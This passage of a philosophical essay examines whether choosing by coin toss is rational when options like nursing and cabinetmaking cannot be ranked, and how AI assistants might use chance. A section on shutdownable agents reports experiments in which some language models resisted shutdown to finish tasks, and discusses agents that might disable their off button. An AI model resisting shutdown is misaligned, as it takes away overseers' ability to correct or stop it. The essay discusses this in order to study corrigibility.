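Kay's solution is a rule called the Backup Permission. Rationality normally requires you to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. If you believe that there is no option you ought to take, or you can't rationally form a belief about which one it is, you still have to act on some basis. Rationality then permits you to choose an option solely because you favour it, although favouring it is not a reason. Suppose a reliable source tells you that two cars are equally fuel-efficient, and you choose the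 blue one because you like the colour. If it in fact uses far more fuel, you have made a mistake, but you haven't been irrational. The rule therefore applies to the woman if, on her evidence, she can't rationally believe that she ought to choose N or that she ought to choose C. She doesn't have to prove that they are incomparable.

If she finds that she is drawn to cabinetmaking, Kay gives her a good alternative to the coin. But the Backup Permission is only a permission, so it doesn't forbid her to toss a coin. It is also less helpful if she longs for the hospital on Monday and the workshop on Tuesday, because she could follow either liking and would still have to choose between them. The permission also applies wherever a liking came from. A recruitment advertisement might have produced it, and a coin would protect her from that influence.

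Ullmann-Margalit had a different reason for treating some decisions as a separate kind. Her essay on big decisions uses "opting" for a choice that a person makes knowingly, that transforms her and can't be undone, and after which the option she rejected continues to matter in her life. Such a choice can change the tastes by which she will later judge it. The woman might come to value being needed after ten years on a ward, or being left alone after ten years in a workshop, and in either case she could be glad of her career.

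This is a problem for anyone who relies on present likings, including Kay. It is less of a problem for choosing by coin, which doesn't depend on predicting what she will come to value. The most practical lesson is to make the decision easier to reverse before settling it by any method, perhaps by asking the nursing college to hold her place for a year while she works for a cabinetmaker.

### Committing to what the coin says

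Someone can accept that commitments create reasons and still deny that choosing by coin means giving those reasons up. Suppose the coin lands on cabinetmaking, and the woman then commits to craft as her reason for being a cabinetmaker. She has the same career as someone who committed without a coin, and the same created reason to guide her later choices.

Chang discusses a similar point, that you may have new reasons after picking an option. Once the woman has taken C, she arguably has most reason to keep it rather than swap it for a slightly worse version of N. Chang denies that she has thereby shaped her own identity, because her later reasons rest on "the rational equivalent of a coin flip". That criticism is fair if someone only tosses a coin, but not if she then commits herself to the option it selects.

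The woman might even make the result itself her reason. Chang allows the acrobat to take her cousin's whim as a reason, provided that it counts in some way in favour of the circus. If the woman resolved beforehand to follow the coin, choosing C keeps her resolution, which seems to count for about as much as a cousin's whim. Chang could reply that her commitment then justifies the choice, rather than the coin. The defender can agree, since the coin was only meant to select which commitment to make.

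A more practical difficulty is that people may be unable to commit to the result of a coin toss. Chang imagines a poor parent who has sufficient reason either to keep her only child or to give him to a loving, wealthy family. Chang suggests that the parent might be able to treat her bond with the child only as a reason to keep him. A parent like this shouldn't toss a coin, because she could not commit to one of the results, and she doesn't need to toss one. Similarly, if the woman choosing between careers can commit only to nursing, she should choose nursing. If she could commit to either career, tossing a coin doesn't prevent her from doing so.

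However, tossing a coin might make the woman less likely to commit to the career. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* (Cheng, 2025) reports a talk in which Chang said that people facing hard choices either commit or drift. You can drift into a relationship with Harry by choosing to be with him without ever committing to a life with him. The woman might enrol on the basis of the coin toss and never make the career her own. This is a real danger, though she could drift just as easily after taking her aunt's advice.

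One might also suspect that creating a reason is just a form of picking. Before the woman commits to craft, she has no more reason to commit to it than to looking after the sick. She has picked a reason, whereas the coin-tosser would have let chance pick a career. Chang accepts that created reasons are arbitrary in this sense, but denies that this is objectionable. Christine Korsgaard traces all practical reasons to the will, and the philosopher Gerald Cohen objected that a Mafioso could then will himself a reason to murder his rival. Chang thinks her own view avoids this objection because people can create reasons only after their given reasons have run out, and the Mafioso's given reasons already rule out the murder.

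This defends the coin equally well, since a coin tossed between nursing and cabinetmaking can't send the woman into anything that her given reasons rule out. So Chang can't object that the coin is arbitrary, and has to rely on what a commitment does afterwards. Suppose the nursing college offers the woman another $1,000 a year once she has started as a cabinetmaker. If she has committed to craft, she has an additional reason to refuse that a coin toss alone wouldn't have given her. This difference matters if the will can create reasons at all, but it only supports committing at some point, which she could do after tossing the coin.

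### When Chang allows a coin

In a 2021 article for the New Statesman, Chang complained that AI is built on the assumption that, of two options, either one is better or they are equal, "in which case you can just flip a coin". Her *Human in the Loop!* (2024) describes a future career app that shows you how often people like you have succeeded in law and in graphic design. She considers it inevitable that some machines will go further and make choices for people. She wants those machines to recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options that are on a par, rather than to be banned.

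Chang's rule about coins is stricter here than in 2009, but it applies only when options are on a par. In that case, she says, it is "never intrinsically permissible" for a machine to toss a coin. She allows the machine to toss one if it is uncertain which option is better, if the options can't be compared at all, or if vagueness makes the answer indeterminate.

Applying the rule therefore requires knowing why N and C can't be ranked. A coin is acceptable if they are incomparable in Chang's narrow sense, or if Broome is right that "better" is vague here, and is ruled out only if they are on a par. Philosophers have argued for decades about which of these descriptions fits such cases, and neither the woman nor an assistant is likely to find out by examining the two careers more closely.

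Chang also qualifies her rule with the word "intrinsically", which she uses for what follows from how the options relate to each other, as opposed to outside considerations such as saving time. Elster's arguments for lotteries rest mostly on outside considerations, such as sparing children a court battle and stopping people wasting effort. Chang's rule doesn't count against those arguments. It would let you toss a coin between cereal and a doughnut, which Cheng lists among her hard choices, if you were late for work. But Chang denies that two options being on a par is enough by itself to justify tossing a coin.

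### What machines do with a tie

Swanepoel and Corks argue that machines lack a mark of agency because they break ties without creating reasons. Their evidence comes from ensembles of classifiers, in which several neural networks vote on an answer. If equal numbers vote "dog" and "cat" for a photograph, the system can break the tie in four kinds of way:

- By logic: it chooses "dog" if dogs were more common in the training data.
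- By mathematics: it compares how confident the networks are, or finds the most similar image it has seen before.
- By an arbitrary rule: it follows the tied network with the lowest index number, which gives the same result every time.
- At random: it generates a number for each tied network and follows the highest.

None of these is a commitment. But the photograph shows either a dog or a cat, so the system is only uncertain which it is, and Chang would let it toss a coin. We can learn little from the example about what a machine could do with options that are on a par.

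Swanepoel and Corks also imagine a human resources manager choosing between two equally suitable applicants. She notices that one belonged to a debating club, takes this as her reason and hires him. They regard this as a full exercise of agency, and rule out random tie-breaking because so much is at stake. The example is poorly chosen, because a commitment may suit a choice about one's own life but is a poor way to decide between other people. If the applicants have equal claims to the job, the manager should draw lots under Stone's just lottery rule, and Broome would say that the losing applicant deserved a chance. That applicant could reasonably complain that the manager had invented a criterion after seeing who met it.

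A language model could easily write "I chose her because she was in the debating club". The words alone would not distinguish this from the manager's decision, so Swanepoel and Corks rely on the claim that machines have no sense of self and no wish to make sense of themselves. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) also argue that fully autonomous robots can't exercise the power Chang describes. An adviser can leave open whether machines have this power, because on Chang's view a person creates voluntarist reasons for herself. Even if a machine could commit to craft, its commitment would not give the woman a reason to become a cabinetmaker.

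Goodman's argument concerns how machines represent choices. Machine learning requires an objective function, which gives each result a number. Let *u* be such a function for the careers. If *u*(N) is larger than *u*(C), nursing wins, and if it is smaller, cabinetmaking wins. If the two are equal, then any pay rise that increases *u* makes nursing win:

*u*(N+) > *u*(N) = *u*(C).

So no choice of numbers can make N+ better than N while making neither of them better or worse than C. Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. He includes the choice between rival definitions of fairness, because he thinks only people can commit to one.

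The mathematics shows only that a single score can't represent parity, not that no machine can. A program could score the careers under many acceptable weightings of security and independence, and recommend one only if it won under all of them. A language model trained to maximise a score can still write that neither career is better, but knowing when that is true is harder. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. If the weightings disagreed, the program could detect that there was no clear winner, but not whether more facts would produce one.

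Goodman mentions an assumption that makes the problem worse for systems that infer what people want from their behaviour. They often assume that people choose an option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. Suppose 70 out of 100 people in the woman's position became nurses. The system would infer that

*u*(N) − *u*(C) = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85,

and would rate nursing higher for her too. If Chang is right, those 70 people may have had no more reason to choose nursing until they committed to it. Their commitments made it the better choice for them and leave the woman's question open.

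Alexei Grinbaum drew the opposite lesson from the limits of machines in "Chance as a Value for Artificial Intelligence" (2018). He argued that a machine should not pass moral judgement, and that chance can keep it from doing so. Danaher offers some related support in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. He thinks we should sometimes welcome gaps in responsibility, where an autonomous machine causes harm and nobody is responsible for it, although such gaps often worry people. One example might be a rescue robot that can reach only one of two trapped people. There may be no time to ask anyone, and a random choice would spare the robot's designers and the rescuers from deciding whose life counts for more.

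The woman's situation is different because she is available to decide and it is her life. If the assistant answers at random to avoid judging, it takes the decision away from the only person entitled to make it.

### Commit, draw or hand the choice back

An assistant that has found no reason to rank N and C could tell her to become a nurse because helping the sick is worthwhile. It would then be trying to commit on her behalf. She already knew that nursing helps the sick and had taken that into account. If she now treats this reason as decisive because she thinks the assistant has found that it is, she is mistaken about what the assistant found.

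The assistant might do better by predicting what the woman would commit to. Cheng reports that Chang thinks machines can do this, but that human and machine values will diverge if the person never actually commits. This seems right even if the prediction is very accurate. Suppose the assistant is correct for nine people in ten. It can truthfully tell her that people who write as she does usually choose cabinetmaking, and she may find this useful. But if it simply enrols her on a course, she hasn't committed to anything, and the prediction might be wrong for her.

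Drawing lots for her is more honest, if the assistant tells her what it did. She then knows that the result doesn't indicate which career suits her, and she is free to commit to it or ignore it. The assistant should also get her agreement before it draws. Someone who asks "Which should I choose?" has not asked for a lottery, and an unexpected result may influence her only because it came from an adviser she trusts.

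The remaining option is for the assistant to tell her that neither career seems better and hand the choice back. Chang is developing systems along these lines. ANU's *Artificial intelligence and value alignment*, an announcement of one of her talks, describes a design that would recognise hard choices and bring in human input, and Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* reports that she has public funding for the work under a British AI safety programme. The assistant can hand the choice back without establishing that the options are on a par. It can say that it found no good ground for ranking them, which is true on Raz's, Chang's and Broome's accounts, and would still be true if the assistant had missed something.

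Handing the choice back can be unhelpful if the assistant does nothing else. Swanepoel and Corks mention that some early neural networks returned an error when options tied. Critics soon objected, and tie-breaking became a standard part of the design. A woman who has been stuck for months gains little from hearing that the assistant cannot choose either. It could instead set out what she would need to care about in each career, and ask whether she would be willing to organise her life around it. It could also point out facts she could still collect, such as how many local cabinetmakers are still in business after five years.

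Wang argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many settings where AI agents make decisions. An agent that books travel for a large company might find hundreds of evenly matched hotels in a day, and if it asked about each choice, its users would soon stop reading the questions. The agent can draw lots or simply pick one, since few people's identities depend on which hotel they stay in. The woman, by contrast, has months to decide and only one such question to answer.

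She may still reply, "I've thought about all that. Just choose one for me." A refusal would then be hard to justify, because she knows the assistant has no ranking to offer and she is entitled to settle her own affairs by chance. The assistant can run a fair draw with a device outside the model, tell her the result, and remind her that she doesn't have to follow it.

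## Whether choosing at random can be rational

A woman who asks an assistant to draw lots for her may just want the matter settled. But decision theorists have a general argument that a draw can't get her anything better than she could have had by simply taking an option. The argument starts from complete preferences, which means that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a function *u* gives the value of each career to her. If she takes nursing (N) with probability *p* and otherwise takes cabinetmaking (C), the expected value is

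*p* × *u*(N) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(C).

The expected value of tossing a fair coin between two options is the average of their values, so it can't be higher than the larger one. If nursing is worth 10 to someone and cabinetmaking 6, the toss is worth 8, and she should take nursing. If both are worth 10, the toss is also worth 10, so she may toss the coin but gains nothing by it. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, calls this the Bayesian argument against randomization.

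If N and C are incomparable, no single *u* describes her preferences. Decision theorists often use a set of functions instead, one for each acceptable way of weighing considerations like security and independence, and say that she prefers an option only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose one function gives N a value of 10 and C a value of 6, and another gives them 6 and 10. A fair coin toss is worth 8 on both. The first function ranks the toss below N and above C, and the second ranks it above N and below C, so she can't rank it against either career. She no longer has a Bayesian reason to choose a particular career over the coin, but she still has no reason to prefer the coin.

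### Too little time or too little memory

Icard looks for situations in which the Bayesian argument fails. He sets aside games in which an opponent learns your strategy before moving, because being unpredictable is obviously useful there. He thinks two good reasons for randomizing remain, and the first is a lack of time. A footballer taking a penalty should shoot right if he thinks the goalkeeper is even slightly more likely to dive left. But he may have no time to work out what the goalkeeper will do, and he may worry about being outguessed. Shooting at random gives him at least an even chance of choosing the better side. Icard's principle is that you should randomize when you can't think any further and the option that looks best to you involves randomizing. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help the woman much, because she has months to decide and nobody is trying to outguess her.

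Icard's other reason is limited memory, and it holds even for someone who can work out the best plan without effort. For example, a driver might have to pass 35 stop signs at empty junctions. At each one there is a 10 per cent chance that a police officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20, so skipping a stop has an expected cost of 2. Stopping wears out the car, and *K* stops cost 1.1 to the power of *K*. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip 3 times, but a driver who can't remember earlier junctions can't keep track of how many stops they have skipped. The total expected costs are as follows.

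| Plan | Expected cost | Needs memory |
|---|---:|---|
| Always skip | 70.0 | No |
| Always stop | 28.1 | No |
| Skip each time with probability 0.1 | 27.4 | No |
| Stop 32 times and skip 3 times | 27.1 | Yes |

Without memory, the driver does best by randomizing. The benefit is small here, but Icard also gives an example in which it is large. Someone watches a coin that lands heads either 99 per cent or 90 per cent of the time, and has to keep guessing which. She can remember only her current guess. Her best fixed rule is to guess "99" until she first sees tails, and then "90" forever. Since tails will turn up eventually with either coin, her guesses are hardly better than chance after 500 tosses. If she instead has about a 3 per cent chance of switching back to "99" each time she later sees heads, then after the first few dozen tosses she is right at least 77 per cent of the time, however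 long she watches.

Some animals seem to randomize for this reason. In an experiment by Armando Machado that Icard describes, pigeons received food for pecking two keys in balanced sequences. They learned to repeat left-left-right-right when that was enough. When a perfect solution required a pattern eight pecks long, almost all eventually pecked in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from chance.

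Both of Icard's examples about memory involve a long series of decisions, whereas the woman chooses a career once or twice. An assistant that recommends cabinetmaking workshops to thousands of customers is more like the forgetful driver. If it keeps no record between conversations, it can't recommend equally good workshops in turn, but it can recommend each about equally often by drawing at random each time.

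### Two swaps

Tossing a coin can do harm when someone faces several choices in a row. Suppose the woman has an offer of N+, the nursing job with an extra $1,000 a year. A workshop then offers her C. She can't rank N+ and C, so she tosses a coin. If she switches to C, a hospital offers her N, the same nursing job without the extra pay. She can't rank C and N either, so she tosses again and may end up with N, which pays $1,000 a year less than the offer she gave up.

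| First toss | Second toss | She ends with | Probability |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Keep N+ | None | N+ | 1/2 |
| Switch to C | Keep C | C | 1/4 |
| Switch to C | Switch to N | N | 1/4 |

A quarter of the time, she ends up with a worse job than the one she started with, although neither swap seemed unreasonable when she made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this kind of situation a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves someone badly even though each seems well suited to her concerns. If the hospital also charged a fee for each swap, it could make money from her indecision. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Gustafsson uses one in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that rationality requires complete preferences.

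A simple repair is never to take an option worse than one you have already given up. Once the woman has given up N+, she must refuse N, so there is no second toss. She ends with N+ half the time and C half the time, and her chance of ending with N falls from 1/4 to zero.

However, this rule doesn't help if the offers come in a different order. Suppose she starts with N, and will hear about N+ only if she first switches to C. If she tosses a coin at the first step, she stays with N half the time, even though she could have had N+. The rule allows this because she hasn't given up anything better than N. She needs to look ahead as well, and reject any plan that leaves her with N when another plan would get her N+. An exchange about *Why Not Subagents* on the forum LessWrong makes the same point with pizzas. An agent has a mushroom pizza and can trade it for anchovy, which it can't rank against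 mushroom. If it knows that it could then trade the anchovy for pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, the Caprice Rule requires it to make at least the first trade. Similarly, the woman should accept C without tossing a coin, and toss one only when she has to choose between C and N+.

This requires her to know which offers are coming. If she doesn't, she may miss N+, but that can happen to anyone. For example, someone who slightly preferred N to C would also refuse the first swap.

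Sami Petersen developed a general version of the repair for AI agents in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can't force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic, which is a stronger property, if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The rule against taking something worse than you gave up prevents the sequence from N+ to N, but an agent must also look ahead to be opportunistic. Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, according to PhilPeople. It characterises the most permissive preference-based choice rule for an agent whose preferences are incomplete but transitive. The question is how little such an agent has to give up to stay consistent over time.

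### Whether the repair completes her preferences

A reader of Petersen's post objected that the repaired agent only seems to have incomplete preferences, because once it settles on a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If the woman switches from N+ to C and then refuses N, her choices are consistent with ranking C first, N+ second and N last.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen replies that the question is whether repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent may permissibly take, an effect he calls trammelling. He argues that trammelling doesn't happen when the agent knows what it will face or is uncertain about it, and that it happens only to a limited extent when the agent is unaware of some possibilities. In the example of the two swaps, the woman could permissibly end up with N+ or C before the repair, and she still can after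 it. She has lost only the possibility of ending up with N, which she didn't need because she could have had N+.

The observer's explanation also fails if she faces the choices many times, starting afresh each time. Suppose she tosses a coin whenever she has to choose between N+ and C or between N and C, but always takes N+ over N. By the small-improvement test, she can't be indifferent in both cases where she tosses. So no single ranking fits all her choices, although a different ranking might fit each occasion.

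Williams considers a similar possibility in his work on indeterminacy, where he asks what Alpha would do if the makers of the Cabinet wiped his memory and repeated their offer many times. Williams defends an inconstant pattern, in which Alpha sometimes pays and sometimes refuses the same offer. He says Alpha could keep his choices from conflicting over time either by remaining unsettled and recording his past choices, or by making up his mind arbitrarily whenever he has to act.

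The woman would refuse N in either case. If she only keeps a record, she refuses it because she once had N+. If she had never had N+, she would still toss a coin between N and C. If she has decided in favour of craft, she refuses N because she now cares more about craft. The first kind of repair leaves her preferences incomplete, while the second fills a gap in them and resembles the commitment that Chang recommends.

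She could also avoid the loss without tossing a coin, by keeping what she has unless something better comes along. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses an analysis of rational choice with incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with the status quo and value things more once they own them. For someone who can't rank her options, these habits can be an easy way to avoid such losses, though psychologists usually treat them as mistakes. She still has to look ahead to avoid missing N+.

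Another response is to question how preferences determine what someone may do. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to argue that agents can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over time. He thinks the link between preference and rational permission is subtler than people usually assume. That seems right for the two swaps. The woman may take N over C if these are her first two options, but it doesn't follow that she may take N after giving up N+ for C.

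All of these repairs except keeping what she has require some memory of what came before, so an assistant with no record of earlier conversations can't use the others. If it helped the woman give up N+ last week and she asks it to toss a coin between C and N today, it won't notice a problem unless she mentions N+. Limited memory was one of Icard's reasons to randomize, but here it makes randomizing risky.

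### Two boxes and a dollar

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) raises a puzzle about incomplete preferences that involves only one choice. In a version adapted to the two careers, somebody has a contract for N and a contract for C, and tosses a fair coin to decide which goes in the first of two closed boxes and which in the second. He then adds a dollar to the second box. The woman doesn't see how the coin landed and may take one box.

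| | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | N | C + $1 |
| Tails | C | N + $1 |

It seems obvious that she should take the second box, since both boxes give her an even chance of each career but only the second adds a dollar. The second box stochastically dominates the first, because it replaces each prize with one she prefers and keeps the chances the same. We can also imagine a third box that contains N + $1 if the coin lands heads and C + $1 if it lands tails. This box is better than the first however the coin lands. It offers the same chances of the same prizes as the second box, so the second box should be just as good.

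But suppose she could look inside. If the coin had landed heads, she would see N in the first box and C + $1 in the second, and a dollar isn't enough to make her prefer C. If it had landed tails, she would see C and N + $1, and again have no preference. So she knows before choosing that the second box contains nothing she prefers to what is in the first, and it is hard to see how she could be required to take it. Lederman reports that the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield regards such a requirement as a fetish for expected value, and objects that it forces people to make choices they are certain will not lead to any improvement in value.

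Ralf Bader replies that the case for the second box doesn't depend on expected values, because stochastic dominance is enough. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* also defends taking the second box and rejects the argument from what she would think with full information. One reason to doubt that argument is that looking inside the boxes would leave her unable to rank their contents, which is different from showing her that they are equally good. If a friend who had looked told her "I can't say which you should prefer", the friend wouldn't be advising her to ignore the dollar.

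Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, has a stronger reply. He imagines Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons and can't always rank one against the other. She can't say whether gaining four matchsticks would make up for losing two marbles, for instance. She values each additional marble as much as the last, and likewise each matchstick, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. Consider two games that depend on the same coin:

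| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Lose 4 matchsticks | Lose 2 marbles |
| Tails | Gain 4 matchsticks | Gain 4 marbles |
| Average | Nothing | Gain 1 marble |

Mira should value the first game at nothing and the second at one free marble, so she should prefer the second. But if the coin lands heads, the second game leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles than the first, and she can't rank that difference. If it lands tails, the second game leaves her with four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks, and she doesn't prefer that result either. The principle that lets the woman take the first box would therefore also let Mira take the first game. Lederman considers this strong evidence against the principle. This result should worry anyone who thinks people can assess simple bets on marbles alone or matchsticks alone in the usual way.

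The argument for the second box seems better overall, and taking that box would also be sensible as a policy. If 100 women faced these boxes and all took the second, about half would become nurses and half cabinetmakers, just as if they had all taken the first, but together they would have $100 more. Not everyone accepts this reasoning, and *Hard Choices Made Harder* builds on Hare's puzzle to argue that no decision theory can satisfy all of a handful of requirements that are each plausible on their own.

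In Hare's puzzle without the dollar, shuffling gives the woman an even chance of N or C from either box. The boxes are therefore equally good prospects, although the careers themselves are incomparable. Adding a dollar to one box would make it better than the other, as expected of equally good options. The two ways of matching the careers to the sides of a coin are also equally good prospects. Once she opens her box, she has one career, and it is again incomparable with the one she didn't get.

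### When the toss is better than staying put

Suppose the woman can also keep her present office job. The two functions that gave N values of 10 and 6, and C values of 6 and 10, both give the office job 7. She can't rank N against the office job, because N is better on one function and worse on the other, and the same is true of C. But a coin toss between N and C is worth 8 on both functions. According to this theory, she prefers the toss to her present job, even though she prefers neither N nor C to that job.

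Lederman finds such a preference bizarre in someone who doesn't care about coin tosses for their own sake. He proposes Negative Dominance, the principle that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second, because otherwise nothing explains your preference. Yet he shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with two principles that look harmless. One is that Mira should value a bet on marbles alone, or on matchsticks alone, at its average. The other is Independence, which implies that if Mira is indifferent between two gambles, she should stay indifferent when each is mixed in the same way with a third.

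The proof starts with a four-sided die. We can write (4, −2) to mean that Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles.

1. Mira should be indifferent between having nothing happen and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same goes for an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles.
2. By Independence, she should also be indifferent between nothing and a die roll with four equally likely results: (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
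3. Add four marbles to the second result and four matchsticks to the last. The die roll now gives (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) or (4, −4). This is an improvement, so she should prefer it to nothing.
4. The results (−4, 4) and (0, 4) both include four marbles and lose two matchsticks on average, so an even chance of them is as good as (−2, 4). In the same way, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
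5. By Independence again, the improved die roll is as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). So Mira should prefer that toss to nothing.

But Mira doesn't prefer either (−2, 4) or (4, −2) to nothing, so her preference for the toss violates Negative Dominance.

If we keep Independence, the woman has a new reason to toss a coin. The toss beats her office job on every acceptable weighting of security and independence, while simply picking nursing or cabinetmaking beats it on only some. But the advantage disappears as soon as the coin lands, because she then has a career she doesn't prefer to the office job.

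She might explain her preference by saying that the office job is never the best of the three options. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that someone may choose an option only if it is best on at least one of her value functions. The office job is worth 7, and on every weighting between our two functeither nursing or cabinetmaking is worth at least 8, so under Levi's rule she may not keep the office job when all three are available. The toss would then make sense. But the rule would let her keep the office job if either nursing or cabinetmaking were the only alternative. Lederman finds it implausible that having both alternatives should make keeping it irrational.

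Broome's vagueness reading offers a better explanation. Suppose it is definitely true that at least one of the two careers is better for her than the office job, but not definite which. Lederman suggests that a toss could then be definitely better than keeping the office job, even though neither result of the toss would be definitely better. He doesn't think this fully solves the problem, because the vagueness reading still has to explain why the toss would be definitely better. It also doesn't help anyone who thinks, with Raz or Chang, that neither career is better than the office job.

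We could instead keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. Lederman develops such a theory, in which Mira values a gamble at its average only if she can rank every pair of its prizes. She would then value an even chance of (4, 4) and (−2, −2) at its average, (1, 1), but needn't do the same for the toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). The theory still requires the woman to take the second of Hare's boxes, but it lets her keep the office job. Lederman has doubts about this theory too. The "nuclear option", as he calls it, is to conclude that rational preferences must be complete.

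In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue more directly for that conclusion. They combine a version of Negative Dominance with an *ex ante* Pareto principle. Under the Pareto principle, one lottery is better than another if it gives some people a stochastically dominant prospect and everyone else an equally good one. Given some modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out many forms of incompleteness in what is morally better or better for a person.

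A simpler example shows how the clash arises, though it needs a stronger Pareto principle than theirs. Suppose one policy would benefit Ann by 4 and harm Ben by 2, and another would do the reverse. If we can't weigh Ann's interests precisely against Ben's, we may judge that neither policy is better than doing nothing. But tossing a coin to choose between the policies gives each person an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 2, which could be a good gamble for both. The toss would then be better than doing nothing, although neither policy would be.

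The Pareto principle is more persuasive for people than for aspects of a single life. Ann and Ben both have an interest in good prospects, and someone who refused the toss would have to explain the refusal to them. Security and independence have no such interests, as Lederman points out, so the woman can refuse a toss without treating either of them badly. His puzzle about Mira is therefore the harder one for a person deciding alone. It shows that she can't keep all four of incomplete preferences, Independence, Negative Dominance and the ordinary way of valuing simple bets. But it doesn't settle which she should give up, and she may be more confident that she can't rank N and C than that Independence is true.

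### Training agents to choose at random

Missing preferences might be useful in an AI agent that people need to be able to switch off. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considered agents that can influence whether somebody presses their off button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates his six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. Under these assumptions, an agent will prevent shutdown if it expects to do more good by running, and cause shutdown if it expects the opposite. Experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), suggest that unfinished tasks lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown.

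An agent that was indifferent between a short run and a long one would still resist shutdown as soon as the long run offered a tiny additional benefit, just as a person choosing between two equally good careers would switch to whichever paid a dollar more. Thornley therefore wants agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths, even when one of them improves slightly.

He and Alexander Roman, with colleagues, described a way to train such agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). They trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids, where an agent could delay its own shutdown to get a longer run. An agent earned less for a run if it had already chosen that length earlier in a series of runs. The agents learned to collect coins effectively in runs of either length, and to choose between the lengths at random.

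A simplified calculation shows why this reward favours chance. Suppose a series has two runs, and a good run earns 1, or 0.9 if it repeats the earlier length. An agent that always chooses the long run earns 1.9. An agent that could remember its first run would choose the other length next time and earn 2. If it can't remember, it does best by choosing each length half the time, which earns

½ × 2 + ½ × 1.9 = 1.95.

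Like Icard's forgetful driver, the agent randomizes because it has no memory and can't get more reward any other way. A memoryless agent that cared only about total reward would do the same, even though its preferences would be complete. Random behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that an agent lacks a preference. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) traces deliberate randomizing in people to indifference and hedging as well as to incomplete preferences.

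Better evidence would come from applying the small-improvement test to how often an agent chooses each option. Suppose an agent chooses a long run over a short one half the time. We then add a coin to the long run, having checked that the agent takes the extra coin 99 per cent of the time when both runs are long. An indifferent agent would now always choose the long run. An agent with complete preferences that acts on them noisily would nearly always choose it too. If its choices follow the exponential rule that Goodman describes, the extra coin is worth ln(99/1) ≈ 4.6 to it, and it would also choose the long run with the coin over the short one 99 per cent of the time. If the agent still chooses the long run about half the time, neither indifference nor noise explains its choices, and it becomes more plausible that its preferences are incomplete.

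Even with this result, the agent might be drawing a new complete ranking at random before each run and following it. Its choices could show the same frequencies, although it would never lack a preference when choosing. When its ranking favoured a long run, it might well give something up to keep its off button out of reach. For shutdown, it matters whether the agent would ever make such a sacrifice to change how long it runs, so a test should offer it that trade directly.

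Thornley addresses this problem in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) by proposing agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. He argues that, under further conditions, these agents would pursue their goals while ignoring how likely each length was. Such an agent would have no reason to use resources to make shutdown less likely. It might still disable its shutdown button as a side effect of collecting coins, since its lack of preference between runs of different lengths would not make it take care to avoid that.

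## Random order and random selection in an AI's answers

An assistant can use chance without choosing a career for anyone. It can list several good options and shuffle the list. The case for shuffling has four steps:

1. The eligible options, meaning those good enough to go on the list, are incomparable.
2. A fixed order favours the options near the top.
3. A random order favours none of them.
4. An assistant that randomizes the order therefore avoids ranking the options arbitrarily.

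An assistant can rank nursing above cabinetmaking by telling the woman that nursing is the better career or, in a weaker sense, by listing nursing first, which draws more attention to it. Shuffling the list only affects which career gets more attention. To avoid making an unfounded claim about which is better, the assistant has to tell her that the order doesn't reflect merit, and it can do that with a shuffled list or an alphabetical one.

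### A thousand users

There is good evidence that position affects choices. Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023) describes a large online experiment on the screens where people select a default browser. The experimenters randomized the order of the browsers. When Chrome appeared fourth instead of first, the share of people choosing it fell by 7 percentage points, or 11 per cent of its original share. The pre-set browsers, Samsung's and Microsoft's Edge, lost 6 points, or 38 per cent of their share. Position presumably mattered less for Chrome because many people already knew they wanted it. Someone who can't decide between careers has no such favourite, so the order might influence her more than it did most of Mozilla's participants.

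Suppose that people choose the first of three listed careers 50 per cent of the time, the second 30 per cent and the third 20 per cent, whatever the careers are. If the assistant always lists nursing first, about 500 out of 1,000 users will choose it. If it shuffles the list separately for each user, nursing is equally likely to appear in each position, and the chance that a user chooses it is

(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 1/3.

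*Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) uses the term "exposure" for this kind of average, the expected weight of an item's position over all the random orders. With equal exposure, about 333 users choose each career. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 15, so the number choosing nursing will usually be between 304 and 363.

The shuffles have to be independent. Suppose the company shuffles the list once, stores the answer and shows it to everyone. Nursing's expected number of users is still 333, but the actual number will be about 500, 300 or 200, depending on its place in the stored list. The standard deviation rises to about 125. A company that reuses answers to save money could easily make this mistake and still truthfully claim that it randomizes.

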